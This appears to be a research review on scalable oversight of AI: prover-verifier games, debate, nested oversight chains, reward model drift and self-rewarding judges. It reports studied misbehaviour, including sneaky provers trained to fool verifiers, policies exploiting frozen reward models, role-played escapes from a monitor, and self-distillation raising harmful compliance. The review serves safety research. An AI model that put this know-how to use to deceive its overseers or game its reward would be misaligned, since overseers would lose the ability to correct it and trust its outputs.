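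Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers used three different rewards to train separate sneaky provers to attack the verifiers. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute, while some attacks on the 1/1,000 verifier worked until the fifth round. These results suggest using the largest verifier that is still different enough from the prover, but they only place the upper limit somewhere between 1/63 and equal size.

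### Legibility for people and its cost in accuracy

Training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions hard to follow. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their prover for correctness alone, it wrote longer solutions, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training continued.

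The game against a small verifier avoided that. After the researchers excluded four reviewers who did no better than chance, the main test had 75 paid reviewers and nearly 16,000 judgments. As the rounds went on, reviewers judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, although it solved many more problems. None of the reviewers had taken part in training, so training the prover to be clear to a small model also made its solutions clearer to people.

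The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. People found them harder to judge in later rounds, which suggests the flaws became subtler. But this result comes from a pilot with ten reviewers who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, while the prover trained only for correctness solved about 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). This loss of accuracy is known as the *legibility tax*. The prover uses the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so training it to explain simply can interfere with finding the answer.

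### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee give these jobs to two models. They train a *solver* to get the right answer, without requiring it to be clear. They then freeze the solver and train a *translator* to rewrite its solutions. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In the sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must write a convincing solution that reaches a different one. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution, with correct labels.

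This changes completeness, which in the original game required the prover to be right on every problem. In the new version, it only requires the verifier to accept the translation when the solver's answer is right. If the solver is wrong, the ideal result is a clear translation that the verifier rejects. During training, a faithful translation of a wrong answer therefore never earns a positive reward, however convincing it is.

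Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier, again on grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could lose little accuracy. The ordinary game's low score exaggerates the translator's advantage, because the prover in that game had no separate space to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been a main cause of the accuracy loss.

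It is less certain whether the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. But Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. In a preliminary run with a verifier a third of the size, legibility improved only to a limited extent, so the accuracy result does not show that the method works across a wider gap between translator and verifier.

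### The size of the gap each protocol has bridged

Debate has worked in training when the judge's solving accuracy was about 8 points below that of the model being trained. Kenton and colleagues' judge scored 66.7%, compared with the debate-trained policy at its peak. Weakening the judge probably widened that gap, but the weakened judge was the same model with less room to reason, so the experiment doesn't show how debate would work with a judge from a much less capable generation of models.

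A critique from Gemini 3.1 Pro helped a judge that scored 50 points lower at solving problems, but this was without training, so no policy had learned to exploit the judge. Critiques that improve verdicts on ordinary answers may help less after a solver and an opponent have each been trained for thousands of updates to persuade the judge.

Kirchner and colleagues worked across a thousandfold difference in compute, which looks far larger, but their verifier had advantages that a frozen debate judge lacks. It was trained on correct labels and was exposed to the prover's newest tricks in every round. The tasks were also easier. Where such labels exist, developers can reward correct answers directly, as Kim and Lee did with their solver, and use the verifier only to make the solutions easier to check. For tasks without labels, they would have to hope that a model that learned to write clearly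 on labelled problems would also do so on unlabelled ones, which neither study tested.

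## Raising the overseer in steps

Debate has worked in training only when the judge was slightly weaker than the model it judged. If new models become much stronger than every trusted judge, developers will need another way to keep the gap small. Several proposals would do this by strengthening the overseer as the model improves, but they differ in where the stronger overseer comes from.

### Copies of the learner as overseer

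Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed *iterated amplification* in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model and combines the replies. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly. The person and the copies together are the overseer. As the model improves, so do its copies, which keeps the overseer "modestly smarter" than the model alone.

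This plan keeps the overseer slightly stronger than the model. It assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. In one, a permutation rearranges 64 items, and the model must work out where an item ends up after many repetitions. To find its position after 20 repetitions, the overseer asks where it is after ten, then where ten more would take it. The model learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on correct answers. This training needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

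A hand-written program split up the problems in these tests, and the simplest subquestions always got correct answers, so the results don't show that people can split up real problems well enough. They do show how errors can build up. The overseer was slightly less accurate on longer problems than the model was on the shorter ones they depended on, because several subanswers had to be right at once. If two subanswers are each right 95% of the time, independently, both are right only about 90% of the time.

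In a variant from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the person with access to the model supplies answers for it to imitate and also inspects it at intervals during training.

### Assistants for the evaluator

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*. A user's feedback trains a reward model, which trains a first agent. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second, more capable agent, which can help evaluate a third.

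One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. None of the assistants needs to be able to write a novel. The overseer can therefore be worse than the learner at producing work, as long as the user and assistants together can judge it well enough.

The plan assumes that evaluating is easier than producing, and that each assistant's task is simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps to evaluate. The user also has to divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If the evaluation skips the novel's ending, the agent may do anything with it. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a division and another look for what it omits.

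*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested a related assumption, that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work. It found that this was true in experiments with people, models and both, and that the same holds at further levels. An evaluator who can't assess an answer might therefore be able to assess an argument about a critique of it. The evaluator would still depend on the earlier critiques containing the right objections.

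### Each generation overseeing the next

In a third plan, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. The gap is negative but small at every step. The plan assumes that oversight works across each small gap and that a model that passes this oversight is fit to oversee the next.

In 2023, OpenAI had a goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to the Transformer news article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led that effort, argued that people would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Leike, who now leads a research team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence directly.

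Shah, Irpan and colleagues also discuss this kind of chain, which they call bootstrapping, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Their oversight plan uses AI systems to help explain why a system produced a given output. They aim for a training signal as good as one from a person who understood all those reasons and had unlimited time to reflect.

The main objection concerns work that people can't check. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks, because people's judgment is flawed and they miss the researchers' errors. The post lists scalable oversight among the hard-to-supervise tasks. Leike, by contrast, counts it among the areas where researchers can measure progress, using the performance gap recovered. But calculating this metric requires correct answers,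 so it measures progress only on tasks that someone can already check. The dispute is over whether a method that works on those tasks also works on harder ones.

### A formula for success over several steps

Engels and colleagues turned the plan of successive generations into a calculation, which they call *nested scalable oversight*. In their games, an overseer tries to catch an adversary. If the overseer has a domain Elo of $E_O$ and the adversary has one of $E_A$, the overseer wins with probability

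$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_A-E_O)/400}}.$$

The overseer wins 50% of the time if the ratings are equal, 24% if it is 200 points behind and 9% if it is 400 points behind.

Each model has one domain rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. Both follow the flat, rising, flat curve described earlier. For a model with general Elo *g*,

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_{\text{low}} & g\le g_1\\ E_{\text{low}}+m\,(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_{\text{high}} & g\ge g_2,\end{cases}$$

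where *m* is the slope of the rising part. Engels and colleagues show that only the rising parts matter for choosing the number of steps. An overseer already on the upper plateau, for instance, gains nothing from more general ability, so it should face the final adversary at once.

Let $\Delta_g$ be the difference in general Elo between the first overseer and the final adversary, and $\Delta_d$ the difference between their domain ratings. A chain of *n* steps divides $\Delta_g$ into *n* equal parts. At each step, the overseer faces an adversary $\Delta_g/n$ points above it in general Elo. If the adversary loses, it becomes the next overseer. The chain succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

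If both slopes are 1, the calculation becomes simple. The adversary in the first step is $\Delta_g-\Delta_g/n$ points below the final one in general Elo, so its domain rating is lower by the same amount. Its lead over the first overseer is therefore $\Delta_d-\Delta_g+\Delta_g/n$. Both ratings rise equally from one step to the next, so the lead never changes, and

$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(\Delta_d-\Delta_g+\Delta_g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

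The table shows the results for a general gap of 500 and a domain gap of 300. A negative lead means the overseer has the higher rating.

| Steps | Adversary's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 5 | −100 | 64.0% | 10.7% |
| 10 | −150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

### Why smaller steps do not always help

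Each step gets easier as the steps get smaller, but only up to a point. In this example, an overseer is 200 points ahead of an adversary with the same general Elo. Even with tiny steps, its lead can't exceed 200 points, so it wins at most 76% of the time. Each extra step also adds another chance of failure, which eventually outweighs the benefit of a smaller gap at each step.

The overseer's lead at equal general ability matters more than the number of steps. With the general gap kept at 500, raising that lead from 200 to 400 increases the best success rate from 18% to 50%, in three steps. With a lead of 800, one step succeeds 85% of the time, three steps 93% and ten steps 88%. With no lead, one step is best but succeeds only 5% of the time.

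Engels and colleagues derived the best number of steps for two extreme cases. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number approaches $\Delta_g\ln(10)/400$, or about one step for every 174 points of general Elo. When the game strongly favours the adversary, a single step is best.

They also found that a larger general gap can make oversight easier if the domain gap stays the same. With a domain gap of 300, widening the general gap from 500 to 900 raises the best result from 18% to 65%, in five steps. The final adversary is no harder to catch in a single step, but the models in between are weaker as adversaries, so the steps in the chain are easier.

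### Estimates from four games

To estimate real slopes, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other. They then calculated the best number of steps for each game and the chance that the whole chain would succeed across a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | Change in ratings as general Elo rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate before a judge | The judge improves, the debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
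| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | Both sides improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw hidden in a program | Both sides improve, the adversary faster | 10.0% |
| Role-play of an AI system escaping its monitor | The monitor improves, the adversary hardly changes | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games partly because a judge that picked a side at random would win half its debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. The debate results come from only 20 questions in one dataset. In another of the four datasets tested, neither judges nor debaters got much better as their general ability increased.

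Engels and colleagues write in their summary that the chance of success falls to almost zero at a gap of around 1,000 points. In the paper, debate is an exception, with the chance of success levelling off near 50%. These figures are extrapolations that assume the fitted lines continue well beyond the range studied. The models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so all were within 300 points of each other.

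### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities assumes the steps are independent. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 42.9% of the time. If the two steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 42.9% of the time instead of 18.4%.

The formula also treats a model that passes one step as a fully reliable overseer in the next. Suppose an undetected flaw makes that model 100 points weaker as an overseer. The second step then succeeds 29.7% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 12.7% of the time, less than the 15.1% for a single step. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink.

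General Elo is a rough measure too, because it comes from people's votes on chatbot answers, which may reflect taste as well as ability. *AI Cartography* (2026), a statistical study of benchmark scores, found that larger models improve at different rates on different abilities. It also found a general factor that rose steadily with size, which gives some support to using a single scale. But a chain of overseers depends on how fast oversight in particular improves, and the four games show how much that rate can vary.

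A single rating also cannot capture the bias that Goel and colleagues found in judges, which favour models that make errors similar to their own. Small steps between generations would pair each model with a similar overseer, which could narrow the gap in ability but increase the number of mistakes they share.

The games also involve no training. Researchers prompted the adversaries to evade oversight, and each played with the skill it already had. A policy trained against an overseer gets thousands of attempts to find the overseer's weaknesses, so the games may make oversight look easier than it is. On the other hand, the adversaries always tried to win, while a trained model might not be trying to deceive its overseer. In the programming game, some of the adversaries' improvement had little to do with deception, because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked, but their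 working flaws were no harder for overseers to detect.

### Chains of real training runs

No one seems to have published a replication of these curves, but researchers have compared training through a chain of models with training in a single step. In OpenAI's early weak-to-strong experiments, passing labels through intermediate models helped on chess puzzles, helped only slightly on language tasks, and did not help on reward modelling.

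Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, also used chess puzzles. They trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer was right, then kept only the answers the network rated most likely to be right. Each student became the next teacher, in a chain that started with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and ended with a 14-billion-parameter one.

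Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result on mathematics in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation to pass its skill up through larger models. The teacher's probabilities supplied the reward. In a variant, the reward was the change that training had made to those probabilities.

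| Training of the 14B student | Directly from the smallest model | Through a chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, unfiltered labels | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Chess, filtered labels | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| Mathematics, teacher's probabilities | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Mathematics, change in teacher's probabilities | 79.9% | 79.4% |

The losses in mathematics are small and come from single runs, so they are better evidence that the chain didn't help than that it made results worse. But every chain that Bao and colleagues tried did worse than the direct step.

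A better score did not make an intermediate model a better teacher. The 1.5B model in the main chain scored 53.0% and the original 0.5B expert scored 39.8%, yet a 3B student learned slightly less from the 1.5B model than from the expert. In a separate test, a 7B student peaked at 77.5% with a fully trained 1.5B teacher that scored 63.6%, but at 73.8% with a partly trained 3B teacher that scored 66.0%. Bao and colleagues suggest that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it has something new to teach. One possible explanation is that each step passes on only part of what the expert learned.

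The filter in the chess chain added new information because it learned from puzzles with known answers, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained new filters as the chain went on. Without filtering, the chain gained only one point at 14B. The filtered chain's success is therefore good evidence for combining small steps with some correct labels, but weak evidence for a chain in which each model is supervised only by the previous one.

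### Errors inherited from earlier overseers

Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each generation inherits a fraction *a* of its overseer's error rate and adds new errors at a rate *b*:

$$e_{k+1} = a\,e_k + b.$$

If *b* is 2 percentage points and the first overseer makes no errors, the error rate never exceeds 4% when *a* is 0.5. After five generations, it reaches 10% when *a* is 1 and 26% when *a* is 1.5. A chain can therefore tolerate imperfect overseers if each generation corrects part of the error it inherits. Leike and colleagues suggest doing this by using ensembles or training agents to look for mistakes.

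Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a case where small changes built up. The teacher was the current model with a harmless remark such as "Excellent" added to its prompt. The student was the same model without the remark, and after each update it became the next teacher. The training set was 20 harmful requests, all of which the model at first refused or answered safely.

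After repeated rounds, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model complied with 97% of harmful requests on a separate safety test, up from 31%. A Phi-4 model of the same size went from 26% to 94%. Both models kept their skill at mathematics and following instructions, so ordinary capability tests would have missed the change. When the remark was an instruction not to help, compliance didn't increase. The effect was more severe in larger models.

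These figures overstate the typical result, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the point in training with the worst safety scores. The effect appeared with specially selected harmless requests but not with randomly chosen ones. The model was also teaching itself rather than a stronger successor. The experiment still shows that starting with safe answers and a harmless prompt does not guarantee a safe result after many rounds.

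Some inherited faults shrink instead. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave and trained them further to give similar answers to related inputs, mostly using the models' own outputs. This generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In the simple model above, *a* would therefore differ between faults, and a falling overall error rate could hide a fault that was growing.

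An evaluator that learns from earlier results is especially exposed to this. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected, they may reinforce its blind spots. The outputs it wrongly accepted would count as examples of good work, so the next evaluator would have no basis for rejecting them.

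## Keeping the evaluator matched to an improving policy

A developer can choose an overseer that suits the policy at the start of training, but a frozen overseer does not change as the policy does. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy soon became better than its judge at solving problems. A policy's answers also drift from those the reward model was trained on. A KL penalty limits this drift but does not prevent it.

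A judge's verdicts can become less useful as the policy improves, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. When the policy is right half the time, 11% of the judge's rejections are mistakes, and this share rises to 53% when the policy is right 90% of the time.

### How long a trained judge stays accurate

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges trained on older models' answers evaluate those of newer models. The researchers sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the right answer from a pair, using three training methods for each judge. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a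 judge could not succeed by favouring the better model.

All nine judges trained on weak models' answers were less accurate on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on strong models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The drop may be partly because stronger models' errors are harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found. Unfamiliarity also matters, since eight of the nine judges trained on strong models' answers did worse on weak models' answers than on strong ones.

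Developers may not have to train a new judge from scratch for each generation of models. In tests with one of the training methods, Singh and colleagues continued training the old judges on the new answers. This gave about half the benefit of training from scratch for one judge and most or all of it for the other two. New questions lowered accuracy by up to 10.2 points, a bigger drop than new models caused. Singh and colleagues didn't train a policy against these judges, so accuracy could well drop more when a policy earns reward from a judge's mistakes.

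A frozen judge can remain useful throughout a short run if it is much stronger than the policy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a 26-billion-parameter judge built by their own company. They tracked the judge's *calibration*, which is good if, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. Its average calibration error over the run's 25,600 answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 when they took the underlying model's verdict from its next-word probabilities. The policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, matching a run that used the answer key.

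That run lasted only 100 steps. On problems the policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, and its scores averaged 0.28 when 17% of the answers were right.

### Refreshing the reward model

One response to drift is to replace the reward model at intervals. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the following loop:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
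2. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picks the better answer.
3. A new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, learns from these preferences.
4. A 410-million-parameter policy trains against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

The new reward models' scores came closer to the gold model's with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the initial policy passed about 200, whereas in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences.

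The best results came from training each reward model on the preferences from every round so far. By the fourth round this meant four times as much data, and Gao and colleagues had found that more data helps in itself. But reward models trained only on the newest preferences also did much better than the first one, with no more data, so fresh data also helps.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning the policy to its starting point before each round. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, it could not recover from over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A new reward model may stop rewarding an exploit, but the policy can learn better answers only if it still sometimes writes them.

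### Training the reward model alongside the policy

Developers can also update the overseer at every step, as in a GAN. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that compares each answer with a reference. After scoring the policy's answers, the reward model trains on pairs of right and wrong answers. To make each pair, a rule-based checker confirms that one of the policy's answers is right, and another language model rewrites that answer to reach a false result.

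| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Reward model trained alongside | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed at around step 120, as its rewards jumped to nearly 1. With the updated one, rewards stayed around 0.5. Yet the two reward models were about equally accurate on a fixed benchmark, where the frozen one scored 89.4% and the updated one stayed near 89.7%. The updates therefore seem to have worked by removing the weaknesses the policy was finding, not by making the reward model more accurate in general.

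The method requires reference answers and a checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer. Developers who have both could use the checker alone and do almost as well. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to give low scores to a policy that is learning to earn high ones. It notes that a changing reward makes convergence harder.

### Models that reward themselves

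If a model judges its own answers, the judge changes whenever the policy does. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt, score them and learn to prefer the highest-scoring ones. The updated model then judged the next round. This keeps judge and policy at the same general level, but nothing in the loop ties the scores to real quality, so the judge could become more lenient instead of more accurate.

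*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) produced this failure in a toy setting with 4,096 possible outputs, each of known quality. The judge and policy were separate small networks, and the judge trained on the policy's outputs. In the basic loop, quality rose in the first round and then hardly changed, while the judge's scores kept rising. The table compares this loop with several variants, and its last column gives the final rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

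| Treatment of the judge | Final quality | Judge's correlation with true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updated after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Replaced by the average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset to its starting state at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Updated once per ten, with some true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |

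The frozen judge stayed much closer to the truth than the constantly updated one but led to almost the same quality, so drift in the judge can't be the only problem. Sarr also points to the policy. By the third round of the basic loop, it produced nearly the same output every time, so it had little chance of finding anything better. Slower updates gave the policy more time to explore before the judge drifted.

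*RLVP* (2026) reports that, on tasks where every attempt failed, the policy's own verdicts on whether it had broken a rule were useless as a reward. Drift was not the cause, since verdicts from a frozen copy were no better. The self-judge caught every violation, but the paper attributes the failure to its false-alarm rate of about 6%. An exact rule that assigned credit in the same way worked in every run.

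Later self-rewarding methods often keep part of the reward fixed. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) freezes the judge at the starting model and adds criteria one at a time, giving half of the total weight to the newest. *AudioRSI* (2026) updates the judge along with the policy, but also rewards correct final answers.

### Spending more computation on evaluation

A judge can also keep up with a policy by doing more work on each answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs, using rewards from a verifier that lists a proof's flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier first learned from experts' scores. As the proofs improved and their errors became subtler, labelling them by hand took longer, so the researchers automated it:

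1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports flaws, several further checks vote on whether the flaws are real.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score pass this vote, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof receives a 1.
5. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

The verifier then trains on the new labels. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, eight independent analyses have a 57% chance and 64 have a 99.9% chance. But if the verifier can't recognise a type of flaw at all, more analyses won't help, and a proof with that flaw will enter the next verifier's training data labelled as correct.

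This procedure replaced the experts entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The finished model, which also used verification heavily at test time, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Shao and colleagues tested only the finished system, so their results don't show how much the automatic labels contributed.

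In this system, the overseer is no larger than the learner. In each round, the prover starts as a copy of the verifier, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines proving and verifying skills. The verifier's advantage comes from extra computation and from judging proofs in a separate step. When the researchers asked a prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

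*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to propose ideas for improving machine-learning systems, using repeated votes on each idea from a frozen critic of the same size. More votes led to better policies on some tasks, and the researchers chose 16 to balance reliability against computation. Extra computation is less useful when the judge can't assess the problems reliably. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that verifier-guided search worked less well on harder problems because the verifier failed on them.

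### Calling a stronger judge only when needed

A strong judge may be too slow to grade every answer. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The reward model estimates its uncertainty from how far a pair of answers lies from its training data. This estimate excludes uncertainty that arises because two answers are about equally good, since a stronger judge might not be able to separate them either.

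The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that pits correct answers against wrong ones in appealing styles.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The effect on trained policies was much smaller. On Arena-Hard, a policy trained with the reward model alone had a win rate of 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8%, and sending a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5%. With fewer random pairs, the policy did worse than with the reward model alone, which suggests that differences of about a point may be noise.

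This method should adapt to drift without changes to its settings. As the policy's answers become less familiar, more pairs should exceed the uncertainty threshold, so the strong judge will do more of the grading and the cost will rise. But a policy could still exploit answers that the reward model confidently overrates, because those never reach the strong judge.

### Warning signs without correct answers

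Without correct answers, developers have to rely on indirect signs that a judge no longer suits the policy. One is a sudden jump in reward to almost the maximum, as in the frozen run in *Cooper*, but slower exploitation can look like ordinary progress. Another is a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which was an early symptom in Sarr's toy loop but may also occur when a policy has mastered its task. Testing the judge on a fixed benchmark can miss the problem completely, as it did for *Cooper*'s frozen reward model.

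A panel of stronger judges can show which of the policy's gains are undeserved, as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Each check requires three calls to leading models for every criterion and prompt, and the panel misses mistakes that all its judges share. A provider may also retire a commercial judge. *QUBRIC* used Claude Sonnet 4 for its main evaluations, but Anthropic later retired the model, so the scores in the paper's later analyses are not comparable with the earlier ones.

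Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample answers *y* to a question *x*. They then compare how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric *C*:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big],$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, Δ is −0.3. As the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it, Δ rises towards zero. If Δ stops rising while the reward continues to rise, the policy is probably exploiting the judge.

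In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising until about the end of the run, so it did not indicate when the panel's scores had peaked.

Both the panel's scores and Δ depend on the rubric, so neither measures what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

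### What laboratories report

Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have described the models that grade answers in some of their training runs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers to open-ended questions. Voting over six of its judgments raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of models that judge answers, from 87.0% to 89.6%.

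According to Agnihotri and Kapoor's summary of the more recent reports, DeepSeek-V4 replaced separate reward models for such tasks with the policy itself, which grades answers against rubrics. They say Moonshot's Kimi K2 also critiques its own answers by comparing them in pairs, while Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks the answers in a tournament. When a model grades itself, the evaluator and the policy have the same number of parameters by design.

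These accounts describe how the judges work more than how reliable they are. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that none of the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 or Kimi K3 says whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and that the Kimi K2 report leaves better handling of uncertainty to future work. They also found no earlier study that tracked a judge's calibration on a policy's own answers during training. Published experiments can't supply this information for other companies. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, name the judge in their Gemini experiment, but that doesn't reveal which models grade the versions of Gemini that Google releases.
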